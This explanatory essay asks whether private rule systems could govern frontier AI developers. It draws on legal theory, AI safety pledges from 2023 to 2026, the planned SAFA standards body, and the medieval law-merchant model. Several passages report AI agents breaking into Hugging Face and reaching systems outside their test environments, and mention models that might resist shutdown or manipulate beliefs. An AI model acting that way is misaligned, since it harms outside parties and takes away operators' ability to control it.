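# Could transnational private rule systems govern frontier AI developers?

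## What is a private rule system, and what would one for frontier AI have to do?

A private rule system, or private regime, is a lasting system of rules, monitoring, judgment and sanctions run by bodies other than states. It is transnational when it binds people in several countries. Merchants, sports federations and ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates internet names, have each governed people across borders under rules that no legislature wrote. The idea reached artificial intelligence in September 2026. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies intend to set up their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

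Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models learn from vast amounts of text, images and computer code, and people can use them for almost any work done on a computer. The newest models also act as agents, carrying out long computer tasks with little supervision. Very few companies can build frontier models. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary safety pact. One of the six, Nvidia, mainly designs chips. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek train similar models but did not sign.

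A fixed list would soon be out of date because the frontier moves. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of voluntary commitments, applied only to models more powerful than any then released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Both are now far behind the frontier. 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that SAFA's planners had still not clearly defined "frontier model", and that Meta and many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download, would probably fall outside the first round of assessments.

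The main reason for wanting safety rules is to prevent two harms. One is serious misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, both of which the 2023 commitments named as dangers. The other is loss of human control, in which an AI system does things that nobody authorised and its operators cannot reliably stop it. A modest case happened in 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety test that Hugging Face was not part of. Lawyers call this third-party harm, meaning damage to people who are not members of a regime and have no contract with it. Frontier AI could harm anybody, whereas the victim of a breach in trade or sport is usually another member, such as the buyer of bad grain or the runner who finished behind a cheat.

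### The four tasks of a private regime

Most people have seen private regimes perform all four tasks without thinking of it as government. Regimes make rules, as when football's international federation keeps the offside law the same worldwide. They find breaches, as when a doping officer takes a urine sample from a cyclist at the finish line. They judge disputes. A contract for a shipload of grain may name arbitrators, private judges whose decision (an "award") both sides agree in advance to accept, and if the grain arrives mouldy, the arbitrators decide who pays. Regimes also apply sanctions. A card network, for example, can stop a shop from taking cards when too many of its customers dispute their bills.

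The card network's punishment is typical. Private bodies have no police or prisons, so they can mostly only take away something they provide. How much that hurts depends on how easy exit is, meaning leaving a regime, or never joining it, while carrying on the activity it governs. A shop that loses card payments can still sell for cash, but a sprinter banned by the athletics federation can't get to the Olympics through another one, because the International Olympic Committee recognises only one federation for each sport.

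### Can there be law without a state?

Lawyers have debated since the 1960s whether such systems can exist without governments. In *Global Bukowina* (1997), the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner argues that business, science, technology and sport have globalised much faster than politics, which is still centred on the nation-state, so the law these fields need will come "mainly from the social peripheries" rather than from governments. The title refers to the home province of Eugen Ehrlich, a law professor at the eastern edge of the Austrian Empire who held that law's centre of gravity is in society, not the state. Teubner thinks this view was wrong for Austria but is right for global law. His leading example is merchant law (lex mercatoria), the rules and customs that traders supposedly make for themselves and that arbitrators they choose apply.

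A contract ordinarily binds because some state's law backs it. If the contract is valid only because it says so, the reasoning is circular. Teubner accepts this and describes how the people who draft international contracts keep the circularity out of sight without removing it. They include rules on how to recognise, interpret and apply the contract's ordinary terms. They refer back to standard terms that a trade association has already written, and forward to arbitrators who will settle any dispute. Most importantly, they let those arbitrators decide, as if they were outsiders, whether the contract is valid, although the arbitrators draw their authority from that same contract. In the tightest version, "closed-circuit" arbitration, the institution that wrote the model contract also supplies the tribunal. The result is a private counterpart of the state, with associations as legislators and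 arbitrators as courts.

*Is There a Global Sports Law?* (Foster, 2003) points out that, in practice, only a national legal system can enforce an arbitrator's award when the loser refuses to pay. This is a state backstop, meaning the laws, courts or threats of regulation that a private regime relies on when its own sanctions are not enough. Teubner knows this objection to calling private regimes law, but thinks it fails. On his account, a system counts as law if the people in it sort conduct into legal and illegal and claim that the result is valid worldwide, whether or not a local court supplies the force. He may well be right about what should be called law, but his account is little help in predicting whether a company will halt a training run because a private body told it to. That depends mostly on where the force comes from.

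The opposing view comes from the study of sport's private law, known as lex sportiva. Duval (2019), in *What Lex Sportiva Tells You About Transnational Law*, contrasts a "pure" theory, in which a transnational community has a legal order of its own apart from states, with an "impure" one, in which rules and institutions at many levels mix. Duval (2021), in *Transnational sports law*, examines how sport's rules work in practice and finds states involved throughout. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, the tribunal in Lausanne that hears most major sporting disputes, uses Swiss law to interpret the federations' rules, and athletes can challenge its awards only before the Swiss supreme court, on very narrow grounds. Governments share control of the World Anti-Doping Agency and often control the testing laboratories. Even football's transfer rules, which appear to be the federation's own work,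 rest on principles agreed with the European Commission in 2001 under pressure from a competition investigation.

Duval does not conclude that states are in charge. A private body can put pressure on them, since under the anti-doping code a country may lose the chance to host events if its government fails to ratify the UNESCO convention on doping. The Lausanne tribunal also gives national courts less reason to interfere by taking in Swiss and European law, so the mixture leaves sport with more autonomy than it would otherwise have. Three cases from one field cannot prove that every private regime is a mixture, but they are awkward for believers in stateless law, because sport is among the examples they like best. *Lex sportiva* (2025), an encyclopedia entry on the concept, supports Duval's view. Zumbansen (2013), in *Transnational Private Regulatory Governance*, takes a similar view of law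 generally, holding that markets are themselves created by law and that today's law is "not... law without the state".

Zumbansen and Foster also question the motives behind such claims. People who say that a field *has* its own law can easily move on to saying that governments *should* keep out of it, and Foster calls the idea of a global sports law "a cloak for continued self-regulation". Teubner himself calls merchant law "a corrupt law", in the technical sense that nothing insulates its rule-makers and judges from the economic interests around them. The danger is capture, which is control of a rule-making body by those it ought to restrain, or by some of them against their rivals. In AI, the large developers might write rules that cost them nothing, or rules that only they can afford to follow. 李 reported that people in the industry have already raised the second concern about SAFA, particularly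 for open-source developers.

A private regime also needs legitimacy, which means that people accept its right to rule and have good reason to, either because of how it makes decisions or because of what it achieves. Duval thinks that sport's governing bodies can claim legitimacy only for what they achieve. Athletes have little say in the rules, and courts tolerate this because international competition would be impossible without common ones. Foster rejects the usual defence that athletes consented by contract, calling the contract fictitious because a lone athlete faces a federation with a monopoly. Athletes have no alternative to the federation, which gives it its power and also makes their consent meaningless.

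Frontier developers would be in the opposite position to a lone sprinter. Google, for example, would be one of the private regime's founders, would be far richer than the body meant to discipline it, and could keep training models if it left. Its consent would be real enough, but the body might not have enough power over it.

### Pledges, private regimes and licensed self-regulators

Talk of "self-regulation" in AI runs together three arrangements that differ in what happens to a company that misbehaves.

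A voluntary pledge is a public promise that nobody has the job of enforcing. The companies that made the 2023 commitments intended to keep them until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The Joint Commitment of 2026 goes further on paper, with independent audits and a board-level committee to review internal reports on each company's controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. A pledge can become firmer, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, reads the document as charting a path towards a self-regulation standard, but it remains a pledge until somebody can punish a signatory.

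A private regime has that somebody. Its members submit, usually by contract, to inspectors, judges and penalties that no government appointed.

A licensed self-regulator is similar in that the industry pays for it and largely runs it, but its authority is backed by statute. The standard example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers in the United States. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong, so a broker that FINRA expels generally cannot continue that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

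The plans for SAFA blur this distinction. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described FINRA as the model, but The Information reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. Brokers fear expulsion from FINRA because the government requires them to be members. Without a similar requirement, the companies could copy FINRA's committees and rulebook and still lack what makes brokers obey.

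### What would count as success

A private regime for frontier AI would be effective if it met four conditions at once. First, developers would have to accept costly limits that they would otherwise refuse, such as holding back a finished model for three months while a competitor sells its own. A rule requiring a test the company already runs would change nothing, even if everyone followed it. Second, breaches would have to come to light, including those a company wants to hide. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. The newspaper had seen company emails, but a regime cannot rely on leaks to reveal breaches.

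Sanctions would also have to outweigh what a developer gained from the breach. The system would also have to make outsiders safer, which strict enforcement alone does not ensure, because a club can strictly enforce rules that cover only how its members treat one another. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, doubts that the companies can meet this last condition by themselves. He describes a race between developers whose costs are "borne by the American people", and he thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger.

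Five questions show how near any regime, for grain or for AI, comes to meeting these conditions.

1. Whom do the rules bind? They may cover everyone who carries on the activity or only those who chose to sign, and the most reckless company has the least reason to sign.
2. Who checks? A company may report on itself, hire an auditor, or have to open its doors to inspectors it did not choose and does not pay.
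3. What is the sanction? It matters whether the regime can impose the penalty unaided or needs a court, and whether the offender can shrug it off by leaving.
4. Who hears appeals? Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, on a government scheme for frontier AI, makes the point that a developer cannot challenge a ruling it does not understand, and asks for written reasons and an appeal to a different authority. A private tribunal that answers to the rule-makers fails the second half of that test.
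5. Who bears the harm when the rules fail? Members who suffer from each other's breaches have a motive of their own to keep the rules strict. Strangers who suffer from them usually have no seat at the table.

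## What rules have frontier AI developers made for themselves so far?

Frontier developers began making public safety promises in July 2023 and had made many by December 2026. Nearly all are pledges, and they show how these companies behave when little more than reputation is at stake. They also matter to SAFA because, as 李 reports, its planners want the new body to turn them into working standards.

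### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made content, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, research social risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

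The text changed between the first two rounds. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders would have had no obligations. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed whether the 16 signatories had kept the eight commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied word for word from the text. A company earned a point on an indicator if documents it had published itself by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

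Scores averaged 54% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the 16 scored zero. Three indicators covered this commitment: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Together the companies earned about eight of 48 possible points, all of which went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the Joint Commitment in 2026, earned none.

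These numbers measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has a decent reason not to publish details of its security. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so they had few weights to guard, and Apple had had only five months to act. The 17% figure therefore can't show that eleven companies failed to secure their weights. It does show that outsiders could not tell from the companies' own publications, and a rule is hard to enforce when nobody can see whether a company is following it. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments. The White House created no way to monitor them, and the wording was often too vague to settle what would count as keeping them. They recommend that signatories of future pledges report on each promise, for instance six months after signing, and state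 what they did differently because of it. Otherwise, a company can take credit for things it was already doing.

The study also found that the six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members exchange safety practices and information about threats, but it has no power to discipline them. The scores are weak evidence that membership makes companies more careful, because the members are also among the richest and earliest signatories and have the most staff to document their practices. Membership also probably earned points directly, since two of the 30 indicators concern having a forum for sharing information.

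### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

The next round included companies from more countries. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China, as well as the big American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Such a framework lists the dangerous abilities a company tests for, the thresholds at which the risk becomes intolerable, and what the company will do if a model reaches them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

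That last promise is stronger than anything in the 2023 text, though each company chooses its own threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. All twelve were Seoul signatories. METR did not count the other eight signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu. Publishing a document was the easiest part of the pledge to keep and to check. A published framework can't show whether the company ran its tests honestly or would have stopped.

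Companies also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google in May 2024. Some later changes made the rules stricter. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections against weapons misuse and theft of model weights when it released Claude Opus 4. That September, Google added the risk of models that manipulate people's beliefs and paid more attention to models that might resist being shut down.

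Other changes loosened the rules. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its policy, which was not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were already in place. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

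OpenAI and Anthropic gave much the same reason, that a rule binding only one company gives its rivals an advantage. This is the best argument for a common regime, since a company might accept a limit that its competitors also had to accept. But it also points to a difficulty for SAFA as planned, because members would face the same pressure if strong rivals stayed outside.

California now gives some legal force to developers' own frameworks. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and lets the state fine a company that breaks its own. Each company still writes its framework and can amend it.

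### The plan for a standards authority

The idea behind SAFA began as a proposal for a body that the United States would create. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, called for an organisation to test the most powerful systems before their public release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he modelled it on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, and expected industry to provide most of the funding, because large-scale testing requires expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

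*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models, while smaller laboratories complained that they could not see the rules. The White House had also considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and officials had drafted an executive order for it. 李 writes that the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

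OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together on a standards body, and The Information reported its name and timetable nine days later. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but the administration could not agree on it, which left a purely private body. This counts against the most cynical reading of SAFA, that the companies set out to avoid the government, though it doesn't make the body any stronger.

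李 lists four tasks for SAFA. It would support third-party tests before a model's release and write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also spell out how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, which Wang and colleagues criticized as vague. Finally, it would decide which auditors are qualified to inspect developers.

The working group has not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up, and want to add to the tests it runs. Nobody has yet worked out how the two bodies would divide the testing.

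The membership rules are just as unsettled. Meta and the open-source developers would probably escape the first assessments, but 李 adds that SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks SAFA would set. Three companies would then decide when their competitors' models need inspection. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, was objecting to this kind of arrangement when he accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them.

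It is also unclear how SAFA could apply a standard to a company that never joined. Stan notes that the reports do not set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

The people under discussion to lead SAFA reflect an effort to appeal to both American parties. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed President Biden's science office; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and venture investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who advises CAISI. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI is one of the companies SAFA would assess. According to 李's sources, the working group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

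A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical in the same report, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation. All three of SAFA's planners had helped found the Forum three years earlier. As far as public reporting shows, SAFA was still only a plan in the first week of December 2026, less than a month before its first target date.

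### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

Five days after the SAFA report, the heads of six companies signed a different document at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company should run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
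2. An internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from everyone involved in the first three layers, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. According to the text, lawmakers may one day turn the measures into law. The clause about hacking came after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted that their models had reached systems outside their test environments.

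Mascellino calls this document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These are almost certainly the same document, since the date, the six signatories and the four points all match. When the administration set deadlines in December, one news report also tied them to the Joint Commitment and another to the September accord. "Super intelligence" here simply means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. President Trump favors the term, and on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

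Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the pact only "a start", as did Zuckerberg, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as more or less settled. Trump said that it is very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models, although the pact's third layer is an outside auditor.

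*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the timetable for the commitments, which had no dates for two months. The companies agreed on the timetable with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published it on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
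| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt in-house minimum standards that those controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

Setting dates is an improvement, because an outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But the order is odd, because the auditors are due a month before the internal standards they are supposed to audit against, and each company writes its own standards. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The findings go to the company's own board, so the other five signatories and the public might never learn of a bad one.

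The pledges remain voluntary. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The companies agreed the dates with a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, and they may well not want to annoy its officials. This real pressure comes from the government, and it depends on how much this government cares.

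### The Dumfries House Principles and one company's delay

Britain produced its own document, the Dumfries House Principles, in the same week. King Charles had invited people from the industry and elsewhere to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted the resulting principles. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, which had not signed the White House document.

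Under the ten principles, developers agree to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse writes that their binding force is unclear. It's hard to see how anybody could prove that a company had broken a principle of prudence. The drafting is weaker in this respect than that of the earlier Joint Commitment, which at least requires a company to appoint somebody or hold a meeting. The principles resemble the vaguest parts of the 2023 text.

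Anthropic has delayed training a model without any common rule requiring it to. On 30 November 2026, three days before the White House published its deadlines, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted the time to improve its security and its work on alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continued.

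This is the kind of costly limit that an effective regime would have to impose, and Anthropic accepted it voluntarily, nine months after dropping its formal promise to hold back. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Such forecasts rest on many guesses, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it could be off by a good deal and still be far less than the six-week training delay. Anthropic's research continued at a smaller scale, and no other company had to stop.

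If the estimate is roughly right, restraint by a single leading developer does very little for the public, even when it is sincere and expensive. A pause by all the leading developers might do much more, but no existing arrangement could bring one about.

### How the arrangements answer the five questions

The first three of the five questions, on coverage, checking and sanctions, separate these arrangements from one another.

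| Arrangement | Companies covered | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 signatories | Nobody official; academics scored published documents | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 signatories, some of them Chinese | Nobody official; METR counted published frameworks | Bad publicity |
| Companies' own frameworks | Each company alone | Mostly the company itself | Bad publicity, and a possible fine in California |
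| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Six US signatories | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | No announced penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Signatories only | No named inspector | Unclear |
| SAFA, as planned | Undecided | Auditors that SAFA approves, perhaps SAFA itself | Undecided |

Checks on compliance have improved since 2023, when there were none, but the company chooses and pays its own auditor. Sanctions have hardly changed. Coverage has, if anything, shrunk, because the Joint Commitment has the most detailed procedures but the fewest members. The Seoul commitments included Chinese developers but let each signatory judge its own compliance.

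The fourth question, about appeals, does not yet arise for the pledges, because nobody issues rulings that a company might challenge. It would arise for SAFA as soon as SAFA refused to approve an auditor or decided that an open-source developer's model counted as a frontier model. The reported plans include a chief executive, a chair and scientific advisers, but no tribunal.

None of the arrangements in the table gives outsiders a way to complain or obtain compensation, although outsiders bear most of the harm. Hugging Face had signed no agreement that covered the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Duball reports that a safety group and a law firm filed a class action in a California court to hold OpenAI responsible for it.

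## Did merchants govern their trade without the state?

AI developers face almost no penalty beyond bad publicity for breaking their pledges. Medieval merchants are the best-known example of people who supposedly enforced their rules with that penalty alone, and writers who favour private rules have cited them for decades.

Emily Kadens (2015), in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, thinks the standard story of merchants governing their own trade is false, though she finds it repeated in writing on subjects from aviation law to cyberspace. In that story, trade between distant European towns revived in the eleventh century, when no government had power over both a cloth seller from Bruges and a spice dealer from Florence. The merchants made their own rules from shared custom. They met at great fairs and took their disputes to courts of fellow merchants, who gave judgment before the parties left for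 the next fair. A trader who ignored the judgment lost his good name and then his customers. The legal historian Harold Berman gave the story its most influential form in 1983, and the economist Bruce Benson later claimed that merchants had privately made, judged and enforced the law for virtually every kind of commercial deal.

*The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis* (Dyble, 2025) distinguishes three claims within that thesis: that merchant law was the same everywhere, that it was independent of other authorities, and that it was based on custom. The thesis also includes a claim about enforcement, which matters more for a private regime because rules can work even if they vary from town to town, but not if people can profit from breaking them.

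### Honesty without a court

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) makes the best argument that reputation can enforce rules, using a mathematical model of traders who have no police to call on.

Two traders make a deal in which either could cheat, for example by delivering worse cloth than the sample. Each earns 1 if both are honest and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns α, which is more than 1, and the other loses β.

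| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Trader is honest | 1 | −β |
| Trader cheats | α | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. If they trade only once, both cheat and earn nothing. The model also assumes that α − β is less than 2, so the two traders earn the most in total when both are honest.

Repeated dealing makes cheating less attractive, because a cheat has future profits to lose. How much he cares about them depends on his discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit from the next deal. δ is close to 1 for a merchant who trades every week and close to 0 for one making his last voyage.

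Two people who trade repeatedly can punish each other by cheating back. Merchants at a large fair changed partners constantly, however, so a cheat might never see his victim again. Milgrom and colleagues show that other traders can punish the cheat instead. In their model everybody starts out honest. If someone cheats without justification, the next trader he meets cheats him, and he must still deal honestly with that trader to return to good standing. The next trader punishes him because cheating a cheat is profitable and because a merchant who fails to punish when he should becomes liable to punishment himself.

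Theorem 1 gives the condition under which nobody gains by departing from this system, regardless of who meets whom. The discount factor δ must be at least as large as both β/(1+β) and (α−1)/(1+β).

The fraction (α−1)/(1+β) comes from comparing what a cheat gains today with what he loses at his next deal. He gains an extra α − 1 today. At his next deal he loses β instead of earning 1, a difference of 1 + β, which he values today at δ(1+β). Cheating brings no net gain if δ(1+β) is at least α − 1, which means δ is at least (α−1)/(1+β).

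The fraction β/(1+β) comes from the need for a cheat to accept his punishment, which is to deal honestly with a partner who cheats him. He loses β by accepting it. If he cheats again instead, he is punished in his next deal, where he loses 1 + β. He therefore accepts the punishment if δ(1+β) is at least β, which means δ must be at least β/(1+β).

If α is 2 and β is 1, both fractions equal 0.5. A cheat earns 2 today and loses 1 next time, while an honest trader earns 1 each time, so the cheat is 1 better off now and 2 worse off later. At a δ of 0.5, the later loss of 2 is equivalent to a loss of 1 today, so he gains nothing by cheating. At 0.4, it is equivalent to a loss of only 0.8, so he cheats. If α rises to 2.9 while β stays at 1, the threshold rises to 0.95, and only people who expect to trade very often will stay honest.

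### What a private judge adds

The next trader can punish a cheat only if he knows about the cheating. Theorem 2 shows that everybody cheats at every deal if traders know only about their own past deals and nothing a trader does can affect how his later partners treat him. Gossip may solve this problem in a village, but telling every merchant at an international fair about every other merchant's record would cost far too much.

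Milgrom and colleagues therefore add a judge, called the law merchant, who cannot force anyone to do anything. A deal now has six steps.

1. Each trader may pay a fee, Q, to ask the judge whether his partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader whose partner cheated him may complain, at a cost of C, but only if he paid for the enquiry at the start.
4. The judge, who in the basic model always finds out the truth, awards him damages, J.
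5. The cheat pays or refuses to pay.
6. The judge records any refusal and reports it to whoever asks next.

In the model, traders refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, or who hasn't asked the judge whether their trading partner has one. A cheat who won't pay then earns nothing from that point on. The judge only has to tell traders whether someone owes anything, not report their whole history. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, sees the small amount of information needed as the model's surprising insight.

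The rule that only merchants who asked about a partner's record may complain gives them a selfish reason to check, since a merchant who skips the check loses his own protection. Without the rule, he would be tempted to save the fee and leave the checking to others, even though each check helps deter cheats everywhere. The fees also pay the judge.

The system works if a judgment is at least as large as both the cheat's gain and the victim's cost of complaining. It must also be smaller than the value of the future trade that the cheat would lose by refusing to pay, which is (1−Q)δ/(1−δ).

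One of the paper's examples shows how high costs can get before this system fails. A trader earns 7 by cheating and 1 by trading honestly. An enquiry costs a third of an honest profit, complaining costs 3, and half the value of any payment is lost on the way, perhaps because the debtor has to sell land in a hurry. The discount factor is 0.9. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 cancels his gain over honest trade, and the victim receives 3, which just covers the cost of complaining. Future honest trade is worth 6 to the cheat, so it is just worth his while to pay. If the discount factor falls to 0.8, future trade is worth less than 3, so he keeps the money and leaves.

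A judge might also be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who demands a bribe from an honest trader and threatens to report falsely that the trader has an unpaid judgment. The threat fails if everybody expects that a trader who pays once will have to pay for ever. The trader then refuses, trades with nobody that day and doesn't pay for an enquiry. The judge loses the enquiry fee and gains nothing, so he has no reason to demand the bribe.

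This defence needs a slightly higher discount factor than the basic system does. A trader who gives in to the judge expects no more honest profit, so he may as well cheat his next partner and keep the money. In the example above, cheating would earn him up to 6.67, more than the 6 his honest future is worth, so the defence fails. It works if δ rises from 0.9 to 0.91.

Milgrom and colleagues think it is harder to stop a guilty trader from bribing the judge to hide an unpaid judgment, and they do not solve this problem. The trader and the judge both gain from the bribe, and only strangers lose. Any inspector paid by the people he inspects faces the same temptation.

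The model also leaves out trade between different centres. The paper suggests that smaller fairs found it hard to compete with Champagne's because a merchant could cheat at a small fair and then return to Champagne with his rights intact.

### Who ran the Champagne fairs?

In their 1990 paper, Milgrom and colleagues used the Champagne fairs to illustrate a system that worked "without the benefit of state enforcement of contracts". The fairs, held in a county east of Paris, were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Six fairs a year, each lasting about six weeks, rotated among four towns. Flemish and French merchants brought cloth and wool, and Italians brought spices and luxuries.

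The historians of this trade disagree. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reexamined the evidence and found public courts throughout. The counts of Champagne, who ruled almost independently of the French king until 1285, ran courts at four levels. Village mayors handled the smallest matters. Provosts, of whom there were 54 in 1285, judged commoners. Bailiffs heard cases involving nobles, religious houses and foreign merchants. The highest court, the Jours de Troyes, also took appeals. At each fair the provost judged cases from a wooden lodge.

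The counts also appointed fair-wardens, who appear in the records from 1174. By the 1220s the wardens were holding a court throughout every fair, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people. The 1990 paper treats these officials as private judges. Merchants could appeal the wardens' decisions to the count's high court and, after 1285, to the king's court in Paris.

Foreign merchants also used town courts and church courts. The priory of St Ayoul in Provins had jurisdiction over the town for seven days of the autumn fair, and it had so much business that it customarily sat until midnight on the last day. Edwards and Ogilvie think that competition between the courts pushed them towards impartial judgment. But the competing courts were all public bodies that held their powers from a ruler or the church, and Edwards and Ogilvie write that "there were no private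 judges."

The counts protected merchants beyond Champagne. When a French nobleman robbed moneychangers on their way to a fair in 1148, Count Thibault II wrote to the regent of France to demand compensation, complaining that such attacks would ruin "my fairs". Later counts made treaties with neighbouring rulers to guarantee merchants a safe journey. In 1242–3, after people from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants in Italy, the count threatened to ban every merchant of Piacenza from his fairs unless the victims got their money back.

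The count was a gatekeeper who punished people beyond his reach by threatening to shut them out of a market they needed. This closely resembles the boycott in the model, except that a ruler ordered it. After about 1260, the fair-wardens used the same threat to collect debts. If a debtor had gone home, the wardens wrote to the authorities there and asked them to make him pay. If at least three letters failed, the wardens could ban all the merchants under those authorities. In a case from 1299–1300, the debtor was a Florentine living in London, and the mayor of London decided that he owed nothing. The wardens threatened to ban the merchants of London, not those of Florence, because London's courts had failed to help.

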